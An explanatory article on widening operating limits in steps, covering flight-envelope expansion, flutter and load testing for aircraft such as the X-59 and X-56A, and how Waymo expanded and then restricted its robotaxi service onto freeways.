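# Widening operating limits step by step, from aircraft flight tests to robotaxis and AI agents

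## What an operating envelope is and why it is widened in steps

An operating envelope is the set of conditions in which people have agreed to let a machine work, such as certain speeds, altitudes, loads, roads and weather. The term comes from aviation, where test pilots and engineers start a new aircraft well inside the limits its designers calculated, then move outward a little at a time, a process called envelope expansion. Companies that run robotaxis (taxis with no human driver) similarly add districts, road types and kinds of weather. Developers of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, make a similar decision whenever they let an agent act without a person approving each action.

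NASA's X-59 is an experimental jet shaped to turn the sonic boom into a quiet thump. It first flew at 230 mph and 12,000 feet, and by 7 April 2026 it had reached 32,000 feet. On 10 and 14 April the test team took it to 43,000 feet and to about Mach 0.95, just under the speed of sound, as NASA (2026) reported in *Latest NASA X-59 Flights Go Higher and Faster*.

The robotaxi counterpart is a new kind of road. On 12 November 2025 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, began offering the public rides on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Employees and their guests had taken such trips for more than a year, and the first outside passengers had asked for early access to new features, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo will now drive on Bay Area freeways and in San José* (2025). Baron, in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will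 take to freeways*, reported a Waymo engineering director's warning that collisions at freeway speed are more severe, and that road works and police activity can be different there. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November 2026, after three of them drove into a construction zone and another tried to get past police vehicles that were slowing traffic (Kelety, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026).

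### The flight envelope

*NASA's X-59 Aircraft Builds Momentum Through 25th Flight* (NASA, 2026) describes the flight envelope as the areas and speeds in which an aircraft should be able to operate safely. Engineers usually draw it on two diagrams.

A flight envelope can be drawn as a chart with speed along the bottom and altitude up the side. At the left edge, the aircraft flies too slowly for its wing to hold it up, and it stalls. Along the top, the air is too thin for the engine and wing to carry it any higher. The right edge marks the highest safe speed, which may depend on air pressure, heat, or flutter, a vibration of the structure that draws energy from the airflow and can destroy an aircraft in seconds. The X-59's planned maximum is Mach 1.6 and 60,000 feet, according to *NASA's X-59 Prepares for First Supersonic Flight* (NASA, 2026), so the April flights were still well inside these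 limits.

The other diagram plots speed against load factor, which is the lift on the wings divided by the aircraft's weight. In steady level flight the load factor is 1, or 1 g. In a level turn with the wings banked at 60 degrees it is 2. Lift grows with the square of speed, so an aircraft that stalls at speed Vs in level flight can produce, at a higher speed V, a load factor of at most

n = (V / Vs)²

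before the wing stalls. If Vs is 50 mph, the pilot can pull 4 g at 100 mph and no more. That curve forms the left side of the diagram. A flat line across the top marks the limit load, the largest load that the aircraft should meet in service. Bingelis (1989), in *Stage Three*, a guide for people who build their own aircraft, gives 3.8 g for ordinary light aircraft and 6 g for aerobatic ones. With a limit of 3.8 g, the curve and the line in this example meet at about 97 mph. Below that speed the wing stalls before the pilot can overload it; above it, a hard enough pull on the stick can bend or break the aircraft. A vertical line at the never-exceed speed closes the right side.

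These edges shift with the aircraft's weight and balance, so one pair of diagrams does not cover every flight. Kitplanes' *The Envelope, Please* advises amateur builders to test handling at both ends of the allowed centre-of-gravity range before testing at higher g.

### The operational design domain

For a self-driving car, the corresponding idea is the operational design domain, or ODD. California's regulation, as quoted in Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), defines the ODD as the domain or domains "in which an automated function or system is designed to properly operate". The limits it lists include geographic area, roadway type, speed range, weather and daylight. Waymo filed the letter in January 2026, before the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) comprehensively updated its rules in April, as announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight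 and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), so the current wording may differ.

The engineering body SAE has a similar definition, built on the phrase "operating conditions". Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, objects that SAE leaves the phrase undefined. Shakeri starts from the operational domain, which is everything a vehicle could meet on the road, and describes it by attributes such as road type or the presence of pedestrians. An ODD specification is a list of statements that each restrict one attribute, and the car is inside its ODD when every statement is true. In Shakeri's example, the road must be a motorway, there must be no pedestrians, and the speed must stay below 60 km/h.

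Written this way, an ODD looks like a flight envelope with many more axes, some of which are not numerical. It is also specific to one system, so changing the sensors changes the ODD.

In the January filing, Waymo's ODD covers freeways, city streets, rural roads and car parks, at all speed limits, at all hours, and in all rain and fog. It excludes driverless operation when snow or ice is widespread on the road. A map sets its geographic boundary.

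### Designed for, permitted and in use

That list is the ODD, Waymo's statement of what it designed the system to handle, and does not mean that a Waymo car will take a passenger down any Californian freeway in fog. A permit sets out where and how a regulator lets the company operate. Waymo itself decides how much of that range its cars may use on a given day, and calls this the "approved scope of operation" in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a recall filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator.

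Freeways show how much these boundaries can differ. By 1 May 2025, both the California DMV and the state's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which authorises paid passenger service, had approved an ODD that included freeways. Waymo opened freeways to the public six months later. In May 2026 Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving after seven cars drove between cones into lanes with active construction, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In November the DMV narrowed the permit itself. Its order covers only California, as Potter (2026) points out in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It continued testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

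The same gaps occur when the operating area expands. On 21 November 2025 the DMV approved a much larger area for Waymo, including San Diego and Sacramento. CBS News reported at the time that Waymo had no general timetable for the new territory, though it hoped to carry riders in San Diego by mid-2026. CPUC (2026) approved the matching passenger safety plan on 14 August, nearly nine months after the DMV approved the area.

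An amateur-built aircraft has comparable layers of limits. The designer's figures are the outermost layer. The builder must also fly the first 25 to 40 hours inside an assigned test area. For each flight, Bingelis tells the builder to choose one or two tests beforehand and complete only those.

### Predict, test, compare, decide

Flight testers use a method called build-up, in which they start with the safest test and approach the hazardous ones in small steps. Jespersen's *Deconstructing Myths about the Build-up Approach* describes one version of it as a move from lower to higher perceived risk. A team can order its tests only by the risk it perceives, so if it underestimates the risk of a test, it will run that test too early.

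Each round begins with a prediction, which for the X-59 came from computer models and wind-tunnel tests. The crew then fly a test point, a specified condition and manoeuvre at which they take data. *Test Point Flow*, a guide to test conduct, divides a test point into setup, procedure and recovery, and has the team define entry and exit criteria for each. In practice, the control room clears the crew to manoeuvre only after they report by radio that the aircraft is at the right speed and height.

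The team then compares the flight with the prediction. Jurado and McGehee (2022) describe a continuation criterion, an agreed numerical measure of how well the two match, which helps the team judge the risk of going on. Teams used to set a fixed criterion during planning. More recently, they run a simulation in the control room during the flight and compare it with the aircraft on measures such as angle of attack, load factor and roll rate before moving to the next point. The X-59 team has a tool of this kind, which NASA calls a "real-time digital twin".

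If the flight results match the prediction, the team proceeds. If the results are unclear, the team repeats the test point. If they clearly disagree with the prediction, the team returns to conditions it has already flown safely while it looks for the cause. Bingelis tells even amateurs working alone to fix any unexplained vibration or slight engine fault before the next flight. Larger programmes also pause between blocks of flights, as the X-59 team did in late May 2026 to review its progress before going supersonic.

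Waymo describes a looser form of the cycle. It validates the system before driverless operation in a new area, monitors performance and expands incrementally. Its retreat from freeways in 2026 followed a recognisable order, with restrictions on 19 May, new software from 16 June and a gradual return to freeway driving from 25 June. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reported that public freeway rides resumed on 29 July, starting in Phoenix. But the trigger was different in kind from the one Jurado and McGehee have in mind. A flight-test team hopes to catch a measurement drifting away from its prediction, whereas Waymo acted after seven cars had already driven in among traffic cones.

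### Why not calculate the limit, or fly straight to it

The X-59 has matched its simulations closely in controllability, stability and loads, but the team had to fly it to find out how closely. The flights also led them to make small changes to the control software and eliminate an issue in which the aircraft's systems treated nuisance alerts as caution warnings. A model includes only the effects its makers put into it. They can check it against data from gentler conditions, but only tests near the edge of the envelope can measure its accuracy there.

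A single flight straight to the limit would be quick but could destroy the aircraft. Bingelis warns that flutter can grow so fast that the structure disintegrates before the pilot reacts. The wreckage might show little more than that the limit lay somewhere below the speed reached. So the builder starts at cruise speed, strikes the control stick, watches for oscillation, and tries again about 5 mph faster. Such small steps protect the pilot only if a warning sign, such as a vibration that takes longer to die away than it did last time, appears at least one step before the failure.

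The steps can vary in size. After the X-59 performed as expected at Mach 1.1, it went to Mach 1.4 and 55,000 feet within days, on 12 June, according to NASA (2026) in *NASA's X-59 Reaches Speed, Altitude for Future Quiet Supersonic Flights*. Steps also don't always lead to higher speeds and altitudes, because reaching a far corner of the envelope leaves the space around it untested. By late August, much of the X-59 team's remaining work was in the rest of the envelope, including low speeds and altitudes.

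A robotaxi's operating limits are harder to widen in small steps than an aircraft's, because a pilot can add 5 mph but a car is either on a freeway or not. Waymo practiced on closed courses and in simulation, then let employees ride before customers. Admitting people gradually limits how many trips can go wrong, but it doesn't make any single trip less demanding, since a car carrying an employee encounters the same traffic cones at the same speed. Baron reported that Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said "the edge cases are different" on freeways. If she is right, a good record on city streets is weaker evidence of how a car will perform on freeways than a clean test flight is of how an aircraft will perform 5 mph faster.

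### What happens at the edge

Unlike an aeroplane in flight, a car at its limit can stop. The state it should reach is called the minimal risk condition. California's regulation, as quoted in Waymo's filing, describes this as a "low-risk operating condition" that the car falls back on if its driving system fails or if a human driver does not respond properly when asked to take over. Waymo applies the idea more widely, designing its cars to be able to reach that state whenever they meet conditions outside their operating parameters. If a trained driver is on board, the car also alerts the driver, who may take over and continue.

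A car usually reaches the minimal risk condition by pulling over. Waymo's system chooses where to stop using its detailed maps and what it senses at the time, such as an open kerb or other road users. The remaining risk depends on where the car stops, and is much lower at a quiet kerb than in a live freeway lane.

An aeroplane at the edge of its envelope can reach safety only by flying back inside. That takes time and often height, so testers plan the return as part of the manoeuvre. In Bingelis's flutter test, the pilot dives to gain speed, raises the nose, and strikes the control only once the speed has begun to fall, so that the aircraft is already slowing down if flutter starts. Returning can also be dangerous. A pilot who has rolled upside down after a badly flown gliding turn may be tempted to pull back on the stick and dive out, but Bingelis warns that this can overload the aircraft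 and tear the wings off.

The car's advantage holds only if it can detect that it has reached the edge of its domain. Shakeri treats ODD monitoring, the continuous check on whether the car is still inside that domain, as essential to deciding when to start a minimal risk manoeuvre. A pilot can read airspeed off a dial, but a car has to work out from cones, signs and maps that a lane is closed, and Waymo told NHTSA that its software had sometimes failed to recognise freeway construction zones. Even when a car detects a hazard, it may not stop. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car on a 40 mph road detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, and drove on at reduced speed.

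Waymo narrowed its approved scope the same day to keep its cars away from places likely to have such water. On 6 November it narrowed the scope again so that they would encounter fewer freeway closures. Three days later, three of its cars drove through coned-off sections of freeway, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026).

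## Raising an aircraft's speed limit against flutter

Flight testers most often anticipate flutter by measuring damping, the rate at which a vibration dies away. A sharp tap on a control surface makes a wing shake, and the shaking fades as the air and friction inside the structure absorb its energy. Close to the flutter speed, the shaking fades more slowly. At the flutter speed it continues at the same strength, and above that speed it grows.

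Flutter usually starts when two kinds of motion synchronize, such as a wing's up-and-down bending and its twisting. Each pattern of motion, called a mode, has a natural frequency that shifts as the air flows faster. If the bending and twisting frequencies come close together, the wing may twist at the point in each cycle when the extra lift pushes it further in the direction it is already moving. Each cycle then takes energy from the airflow. Kehoe (1995) notes in *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing* that fast aircraft are the most susceptible, although home-built ones have fluttered at only 55 mph.

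### The first measured tests

The first recorded case of flutter was in 1916, on a Handley Page bomber. Its fuselage twisted while its two elevators, which could move independently, swung in opposite directions. Engineers fixed this by joining the elevators with a tube. For almost twenty years afterwards, nobody ran a formal flutter test on a full-sized aircraft. Instead, a pilot flew each new design to its maximum speed to see whether it was stable there.

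In Germany in 1935, von Schlippe replaced this with a series of measurements. He used a rotating off-centre weight to shake the aircraft in flight at the natural frequencies of its structure, and recorded how strongly it responded. He repeated the test at higher speeds and plotted the size of the response against airspeed. As damping falls, the same shaking force produces a larger response, and in theory the response becomes infinite at the flutter speed. An engineer could therefore estimate the flutter speed from how the curve rose, before the aircraft reached that speed.

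German teams used the method successfully on several aircraft until 1938, when a Junkers Ju 90 fluttered and crashed during a test flight. Kehoe says the probable causes were inadequate equipment for shaking the structure and for measuring and recording its response. American engineers tried the method in the 1940s. According to Kehoe, the crew testing a Cessna AT-8 at Wright Field in November 1941 escaped destructive flutter "by the narrowest of margins".

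The damping ratio, written ζ, is a structure's damping divided by the smallest amount that would prevent any oscillation after a disturbance. Under a steady shaking force at a mode's natural frequency, the response is proportional to 1/(2ζ). A fall in damping from 0.05 to 0.04 makes the response only a quarter larger, but a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 doubles it. If damping declines steadily with speed, the response curve therefore rises gently for most of the way and steeply only near the end, which is part of the danger because the crew then has little margin left before flutter.

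### One clearance, from the model to the next test point

Today the work starts with a mathematical model of the aircraft's mass, its stiffness and the air forces on it. Engineers use the model to calculate how the frequency and damping of each mode change as speed rises. The predicted flutter speed is the speed at which one mode's damping reaches zero. They then vary the inputs, because fuel changes how the mass is distributed, ice and repairs add weight to the control surfaces, and worn hinges let those surfaces wobble. *Aeroelastic Stability Substantiation of Transport Category Airplanes* (2024), a US Federal Aviation Administration advisory circular for makers of airliners, recommends checking all of these.

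The next step is a ground vibration test, usually on the complete aircraft. Engineers support the aircraft softly enough to keep its bouncing as a whole separate from the bending of its parts, then shake it over a range of frequencies. Sensors record the shape, frequency and damping of each vibration mode, and the engineers correct the model where its predictions differ from the measurements. This checks the model's mass and stiffness, but the test involves no airflow, so the calculated air forces still need checking in a wind tunnel or in flight.

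The crew flies the first test point at a steady speed and altitude, well below the predicted flutter speed. It then flies later points in order of increasing Mach number and dynamic pressure. Dynamic pressure is the pressure of the oncoming air, and it grows with the square of the speed.

At each point the crew has to shake the structure, which engineers call excitation. A pilot can strike the stick, as Bingelis tells home builders to do, but according to Kehoe such pulses only excite vibrations up to about 10 a second, and a dangerous mode may be faster. Test teams have also fired small rockets on the wingtips, moved weights back and forth inside the wing, fitted small vanes that swing in the airflow, and relied on ordinary turbulence.

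The choice of excitation can determine whether a test finds flutter at all. In one test in the 1950s, the crew kicked the rudder and saw no sign of flutter, but small rockets then set it off at a speed 5 knots lower. In 1986 a Transavia PL12/T-400 completed its flutter flights without trouble, using control pulses and turbulence as excitation. On a later flight in rough weather, its rudder and tail boom oscillated violently.

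Weak excitation also distorts the measurements. On a modified F-16XL fighter, engineers compared two ways of exciting the structure, natural turbulence and a vane that forced the wing to vibrate. The vane excited all the structural modes, but light-to-moderate turbulence excited only one well, a mode that vibrates 8 times a second. Turbulence also gave consistently lower damping estimates. Underestimating damping makes an aircraft look closer to flutter than it is, which slows testing but is safe. A barely excited mode is more dangerous, because the team may not notice it until something excites it more strongly.

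Between the 1950s and the 1970s, crews commonly held the shaker at one natural frequency, stopped it abruptly and recorded the fading vibration on a paper chart. An engineer then measured the peaks and calculated the logarithmic decrement, δ, which expresses how much the vibration shrinks in each cycle:

δ = (1/n) ln(x₀ / xₙ)

Here x₀ is the height of one peak and xₙ is the height of the peak n cycles later. When damping is small, the damping ratio is very nearly

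ζ ≈ δ / 2π

For instance, if the peaks shrink from 10 mm to 3.9 mm over three cycles, δ is 0.314 and ζ is 0.050. If they shrink only to 8 mm over the same three cycles, ζ is about 0.012. Since the 1970s, computers have made these estimates almost immediately by fitting a mathematical model to the aircraft's response.

The engineers add the new damping value to those from lower speeds and compare the trend with the prediction. They also extend the trend to the next planned speed. If the aircraft should still have enough damping there, the test director clears the crew to accelerate towards that speed.

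Kehoe calls this extrapolation questionable because damping does not have to fall in a straight line. He regards the acceleration between test points as the most critical part of the test. At least with the methods of 1995, engineers watched the raw traces and relied on experience during this acceleration, without calculating damping. Spacing the points more closely reduces the risk but takes more flying. Clearing the basic envelope took 489 sweeps of the shaker through its frequency range for the F-14 fighter and 177 for the Gulfstream III business jet.

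### A worked example

In a hypothetical flight test, a crew measures the damping ratio of one mode as 0.050 at 250 knots, 0.040 at 300 and 0.030 at 350. A straight line through these points reaches zero at 500 knots, which is the first estimate of the flutter speed. Dividing by 1.15 to leave a safety margin gives a limit of about 435 knots.

The next point is 400 knots, where the line predicts a damping ratio of 0.020. The crew flies it and measures 0.012. The fall over this step was 0.018, nearly twice the earlier rate. If it continues at the new rate, damping reaches zero after another

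0.012 / (0.018 / 50) ≈ 33 knots

so the estimated flutter speed is now about 433 knots. Divided by 1.15, that gives a limit of about 377 knots. The aircraft is flying at 400, so it is already too fast and must slow down. The team would normally return to the previous test point, at 350 knots.

Even 433 knots may be too high, because the straight-line estimate holds only if the decline gets no steeper. A smooth curve through the last three points reaches zero at 425 knots, which would put the limit at about 370 knots. By either estimate, another 50-knot step would have taken the aircraft past the flutter speed.

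The low reading could also be a measurement error, perhaps from weak excitation. The team can check this at 350 knots by improving the excitation and repeating the measurement. Staying at 400 knots to check would mean relying on the original trend just after a measurement had contradicted it.

### The 15 percent margin

The figure of 1.15 comes from US certification. The maker of an airliner chooses a design dive speed, VD, above the speeds the airliner flies at in normal service. It must then show that the aircraft is free of flutter at every combination of speed and altitude up to VD, and up to 15 percent beyond it. If VD is 400 knots, the evidence must extend to 460 knots.

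The FAA applies the 15 percent margin to equivalent airspeed, the speed at sea level that would produce the same dynamic pressure. Dynamic pressure grows with the square of speed, so the margin means 1.15², or 32 percent more, dynamic pressure. The current circular replaced AC 25.629-1B, the FAA's 2014 edition, and left the margin unchanged. US rules in the mid-1940s used a factor of 1.2.

Crews fly only up to VDF, the highest speed that the maker demonstrates in a dive. VDF is normally no higher than VD, so the flight tests do not cover the extra 15 percent. Above VDF, engineers rely on calculation to show that the aircraft is safe, supported by the ground vibration test and sometimes by wind tunnel models. Part of the required region could not be flown anyway, because adding 15 percent to the airspeed at a constant Mach number means descending into denser air, and some combinations of airspeed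 and Mach number would require an altitude below sea level.

In the calculations, engineers usually express damping as g, which is about twice ζ. One common method leaves the structure's own friction out of the model, then calculates how much of it each mode would need to stay stable. The FAA assumes that the structure can provide g = 0.03, equal to a damping ratio of 0.015. Up to VD, no significant mode should need any structural damping. Between VD and 1.15 times VD, a mode must not need more than g = 0.03.

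The FAA sets no minimum damping value for the flight tests. It tells the maker to show that damping does not fall greatly and rapidly as the aircraft approaches VDF, and to try to establish a clear trend against speed. If no clear trend appears, the crew must fly enough points to be satisfied that there is no adverse one. In the worked example, the damping of 0.012 at 400 knots would be a warning because the decline had nearly doubled in one step.

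The maker also relies mostly on calculation for damaged aircraft. It has to consider a broken engine support, unexpected ice, fuel in the wrong tanks and many combinations of failures. The required speed range is smaller for these cases but still extends to at least VD. A crew that simulates a failure in flight may stop at a lower speed if other tests or analyses cover the higher speeds.

### How early the predictions become reliable

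Test teams rarely fly close to flutter, so they seldom find out whether their predictions were right. *Flight-Test Evaluation of Flutter Prediction Methods* (Lind, 2003) used data from a NASA experiment that reached flutter. An F-15 fighter carried a test wing on a fixture under its fuselage. The wing was 1.5 feet long and weighed 2.66 pounds, including a boom at its tip. It was built of fibreglass, carbon fibre and foam, with no metal, so that it could break up without endangering the F-15.

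The crew flew 21 test points on four flights, at Mach numbers from 0.50 to 0.83 and altitudes between 10,000 and 20,000 feet. At each point they held steady while instruments recorded the response to turbulence for 30 seconds. For the next 60 seconds, patches that flex when electricity passes through them shook the wing 5 to 35 times a second. Then the F-15 accelerated to the next point. On the last flight the wing fluttered and broke at Mach 0.83 and 10,000 feet, an equivalent airspeed of about 460 knots.

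Lind used the recordings to compare five ways of predicting that speed. Four of them relied on flight data alone:

- Damping extrapolation fits a curve to the measured damping and extends it to zero.
- The envelope function follows the outline of a fading vibration, which spreads out over a longer time as damping falls.
- The Zimmerman–Weissenburger flutter margin combines the frequencies and decay rates of two modes into one number that reaches zero at flutter.
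- The ARMA method predicts each reading from earlier readings and random noise, then checks how close the resulting equations are to instability.

The fifth, the flutterometer, starts from a theoretical model of the wing. Engineers widen the model into a range of possible wings until their predicted responses include the measured one. They then calculate the highest speed at which every wing in the range would remain stable. This speed should therefore be conservative, meaning lower than the real flutter speed.

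In the first comparison, Lind based each prediction only on test points at a single Mach number. The table gives the predicted flutter speeds in feet per second. A dash means the fitted curve produced an impossible answer, such as a negative speed.

| Mach number | Damping extrapolation | Flutter margin | Envelope function | ARMA | Flutterometer | Reference speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 664 | – | 732 | 591 | 652 | 660 |
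| 0.60 | 657 | – | 696 | 715 | 697 | 705 |
| 0.65 | – | – | – | 2,867 | 741 | 749 |
| 0.70 | 780 | – | – | 751 | 782 | 791 |
| 0.75 | – | 843 | 837 | 806 | 821 | 832 |
| 0.80 | 882 | 870 | 884 | 886 | 852 | 871 |

At Mach 0.65, three of the four data-based methods gave no usable answer, and ARMA gave a speed almost four times too high. By Mach 0.80, all four gave speeds within 2 percent of the reference, but three were slightly too high, which is the dangerous direction. The flutterometer's prediction was below the reference speed every time, but its error grew from 8 feet per second at Mach 0.55 to 19 at Mach 0.80.

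The low-speed part of the table is biased in the flutterometer's favour. The wing fluttered only near Mach 0.8, so Lind had to take the other reference speeds from the model and from assumptions about the wing's behaviour. The flutterometer also starts from a model of the wing, so we would expect its predictions to agree fairly well with those speeds.

For the second comparison, Lind combined data from different Mach numbers to predict flutter at 10,000 feet. Below about 350 knots equivalent airspeed, the data-based predictions varied widely, and some test points produced no prediction. With data from higher speeds, the predictions converged on the correct 460 knots. The flutterometer's estimate dropped a little after the first test point and then did not change. It was safe to use from the start, but flying closer to flutter did not make it more accurate.

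The early data had two problems. The shaker often failed to excite the bending mode, so only 15 of the 21 points yielded a damping value. The wing's damping also showed no trend towards instability until about 350 knots, roughly three-quarters of the speed at which the wing broke. Better instruments could have solved the first problem but not the second, because there was no decline in damping to measure at lower speeds.

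Lind suggests that a team rely on the flutterometer at low speeds and switch to the data-based methods as it approaches the predicted limit. That is sensible given these results, though they come from one very small wing, whose calculated flutter speed was sensitive to slight changes in its mass distribution.

Tests of some larger aircraft have been reassuring because damping fell gradually. On a KC-135 tanker with winglets, two vibration modes, at 2.6 and 3.0 cycles a second, coupled as speed rose, and damping fell until the team decided it was unsafe to continue. On an F-16 carrying missiles, bombs and fuel tanks, a straight line through the damping values closely predicted the speed at which an oscillation began. The oscillation stayed limited in size, so the crew could safely fly to zero damping and check the prediction. Kehoe doubts that the same methods could give warning of a sudden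 drop in damping between test points.

### Flying past flutter with the X-56A

Designers normally keep flutter outside the flight envelope by making the wings stiffer, but this adds weight. A control system that damped the vibration by moving the control surfaces would allow longer, lighter wings, which would save fuel. The X-56A, an unmanned research aircraft with a 28-foot wingspan, was built to test this idea. It first flew on 26 July 2013, as Jordan (2014) reported in *X-56A Demonstrator Achieves Successful First Flight*. With its most flexible wings, it would flutter at speeds it could easily reach.

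Lockheed Martin built two X-56A aircraft and lost the first on its initial take-off with flexible wings. *Flying Beyond Flutter with the X-56A Aircraft* (Schaefer, Suh and colleagues, 2023) describes how NASA flew the second past its flutter speed in 2018 and 2019. The X-56A has no tail and pitches easily. As the body pitches up, the wings bend upwards, and at a high enough speed the two motions reinforce each other. Engineers call this body freedom flutter.

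The team raised the speed in steps of 10 knots, then in steps of 5 once the aircraft was within 10 knots of the predicted flutter speed. At each new speed, the outer control surfaces first deflected by 1 to 1.5 degrees for a quarter of a second. Engineers in the control room used the aircraft's response to estimate the damping with the control system running. They continued only if the damping ratio was above 0.04. The pilot then checked how well the aircraft followed commands in pitch and bank.

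After the flight, the team checked the control system's gain margin and phase margin. The gain margin is how much stronger the system's corrections could become before they made the aircraft unstable, and the phase margin is how much further they could lag behind the motion, measured as an angle within one cycle. The team required a gain margin of more than 3 decibels (a factor of about 1.4) and a phase margin of more than 30 degrees. If either margin was too small, or was likely to be at the next speed, the engineers retuned the control system before going faster.

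With an active control system, good damping in flight no longer shows how far away flutter is, because the system may be supplying the damping itself. Schaefer and colleagues therefore used the flight data to work out how the aircraft would behave without it. From that they calculated the Zimmerman–Weissenburger flutter margin, which for two modes with frequencies ω₁ and ω₂ and decay rates β₁ and β₂ is

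F = [(ω₂² − ω₁²)/2 + (β₂² − β₁²)/2]²
 + 4β₁β₂ [(ω₂² + ω₁²)/2 + 2((β₁ + β₂)/2)²]
 − [((β₂ − β₁)/(β₂ + β₁)) (ω₂² − ω₁²)/2 + 2((β₁ + β₂)/2)²]²

If β₁ falls to zero, the second line disappears and the first and third cancel out, so F is zero exactly when one mode stops decaying. F also depends on the gap between the two frequencies, which can start to narrow while damping still looks adequate. On the X-56A, the pitching frequency rose steadily with speed and approached the wing-bending frequency at about 100 knots. The damping of one mode began to fall only after that.

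Predictions from low-speed data were badly wrong here too, because the engineers had to extrapolate so far. At 10 knots below flutter, the prediction was within 1 knot of the actual flutter speed. Without active control, the aircraft became unstable at 111 knots with little fuel and at 114 knots with a full load. Over 31 flights, the team expanded the aircraft's speed range from 60 to 120 knots.

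To confirm that the control system was suppressing flutter, the team switched it off in flight. After a quick deflection to start the vibration, the aircraft's computer froze all the control surfaces for a set time and then resumed control. The team began below the flutter speed, with a freeze lasting one cycle of the vibration, and gradually extended it to three or four cycles. At about 2 knots above the flutter speed, the motion was approaching the test limits by the third cycle. The team stopped increasing speed for the tests with frozen controls but continued to higher speeds with the controls active.

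The aircraft also developed a small, continuous pitching oscillation near and above the flutter speed. Its actuators, the motors that move the control surfaces, did not respond to very small commands, so the aircraft was uncontrolled and unstable until the oscillation grew large enough for them to act.

An airliner that depended on such a system would have to meet a stricter standard. The FAA recommends a gain margin of at least 6 decibels (a factor of about 2) and a phase margin of at least 60 degrees at speeds up to VD. If stability depends on the flight controls, the maker must also show that the aircraft stays free of flutter after any two hydraulic or any two electrical systems fail, however unlikely that is. Active suppression of structural vibration has nevertheless reached commercial aircraft. The FAA's *Special Conditions* for the Boeing 747-8 include criteria for its Outboard Aileron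 Modal Suppression System, because the existing airworthiness standards were not written for such a design.

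## Raising load and altitude limits, and when to stop

An aircraft that is free of flutter can still break if the pilot pulls up too hard, so testers also raise its load limits in steps. To provide a reserve of strength, designers multiply the limit load, the largest expected in service, by a safety factor, normally 1.5, to get the ultimate load. The structure must carry the limit load without harmful permanent bending and the ultimate load briefly without breaking. For a light aircraft with a limit of 3.8 g, the ultimate load corresponds to 5.7 g.

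Engineers test ultimate strength on the ground, where jacks pull on a complete airframe with nobody aboard. In flight, crews do not exceed the limit load. The 50 percent margin between limit and ultimate load allows for weak material, wear and wrong predictions, so a crew that deliberately flew into it would have less protection against its own errors.

### Measuring loads in flight

The load factor is a single number for the whole aircraft, so it does not show how the wings, tail and fuselage share the load. If a pilot rolls while pulling up, one wing carries more load than the other, even if the load factor stays the same. Engineers therefore fit the main structural parts with strain gauges, thin metal strips whose electrical resistance changes as they stretch with the part beneath them. Before the flights, engineers apply known loads on the ground and record the gauge readings, so they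 can later convert readings into loads.

*MIL-STD-1530C*, a US Air Force standard for aircraft structures, requires a survey of this kind with an instrumented and calibrated aircraft. The crew builds up to the extremes of the limit envelope. Engineers use the results to check the load calculations behind the design, measure the conditions expected to be most severe, and look for severe conditions that the calculations missed.

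The survey clause does not specify the size of the steps. Suppose a crew flies pull-ups that should put 40, 60 and 80 percent of the limit load on the wing before attempting 100, and the gauges show 42, 65 and 90. The engineers might attribute the first error, of 2 percentage points, to calibration, but the third is five times as large. Extrapolating in a straight line from the last two readings gives 115 percent of the limit load for the next pull-up, which could bend the wing permanently.

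The crew should therefore stay at or below 80 percent while the engineers find out why the load is growing faster than they predicted. Perhaps the lift has moved towards the wingtip, where it has more leverage. A crew that went straight from 40 to 100 percent would have had only one earlier reading, which could not have shown that the error was growing.

Loads are easier to approach step by step than flutter, because gauges can measure the load in every pull-up. The damping of Lind's test wing, by contrast, showed no downward trend until about three-quarters of its flutter speed.

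### Choosing the order of the tests

Altitude changes how much load a wing can produce. At a fixed Mach number, dynamic pressure is proportional to the surrounding air pressure, so at Mach 0.8 it is almost twice as high at 15,000 feet as at 30,000. If an aircraft's wing stalls at 3.5 g at 30,000 feet, it can produce about 6.6 g at 15,000. With a structural limit of 6 g, the wing would stall before reaching the limit at 30,000 feet, but could exceed it at 15,000.

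Even at constant dynamic pressure, an aircraft's Mach number rises with altitude. An equivalent airspeed of 300 knots is Mach 0.45 at sea level and Mach 0.83 at 30,000 feet. As an aircraft nears the speed of sound, shock waves form on the wing and shift the lift, so gauge readings from low altitude may be a poor guide to the loads higher up.

Testers therefore cannot clear speed, altitude and load separately. A team might hold Mach 0.8 at 30,000 feet, raise the load in steps, then descend a few thousand feet and start again from a low load. For flutter tests, the USAF standard defines each point by Mach number and altitude and requires the crew to fly the points in order of "ascending criticality". The team still has to judge which points are critical, which can differ by hazard. For example, high altitude gives a crew time to recover from a stall, but take-off tests must be done near the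 ground.

### Deciding beforehand when to stop

Before a risky series of flights, the team writes a hazard analysis. *Crash During Experimental Test Flight* (2012), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how Gulfstream, a maker of business jets, did this. For each medium- or high-risk test, the company listed the possible hazards, estimated their probability and severity, and set out precautions and recovery actions.

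If the crew can see a hazard coming, the team can set a termination criterion, a value or event at which the test stops. The team must also decide when in the manoeuvre the criterion applies, who watches for it and what the crew does on reaching it. They should decide all this before the flight, because a crew that has spent the morning nearly reaching a target will be tempted to try once more.

Test crews also commonly agree on a radio call, "knock it off", that anyone may make without first proving that something is wrong. The pilot then abandons the manoeuvre and returns to safe conditions. *Test Point Flow* includes a similar pause in its communications plan for normal testing. The crew reports that the aircraft has recovered before the control room declares the point complete and names the next one.

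Some results are worrying even though they cross no agreed limit. The US Naval Test Pilot School's manual, quoted by the NTSB, has a general rule for both single surprising results and unexpected trends: "evaluation stops until the results are analyzed and explained". The Air Force's flight test centre likewise pauses the affected test points until the team has settled on a plan.

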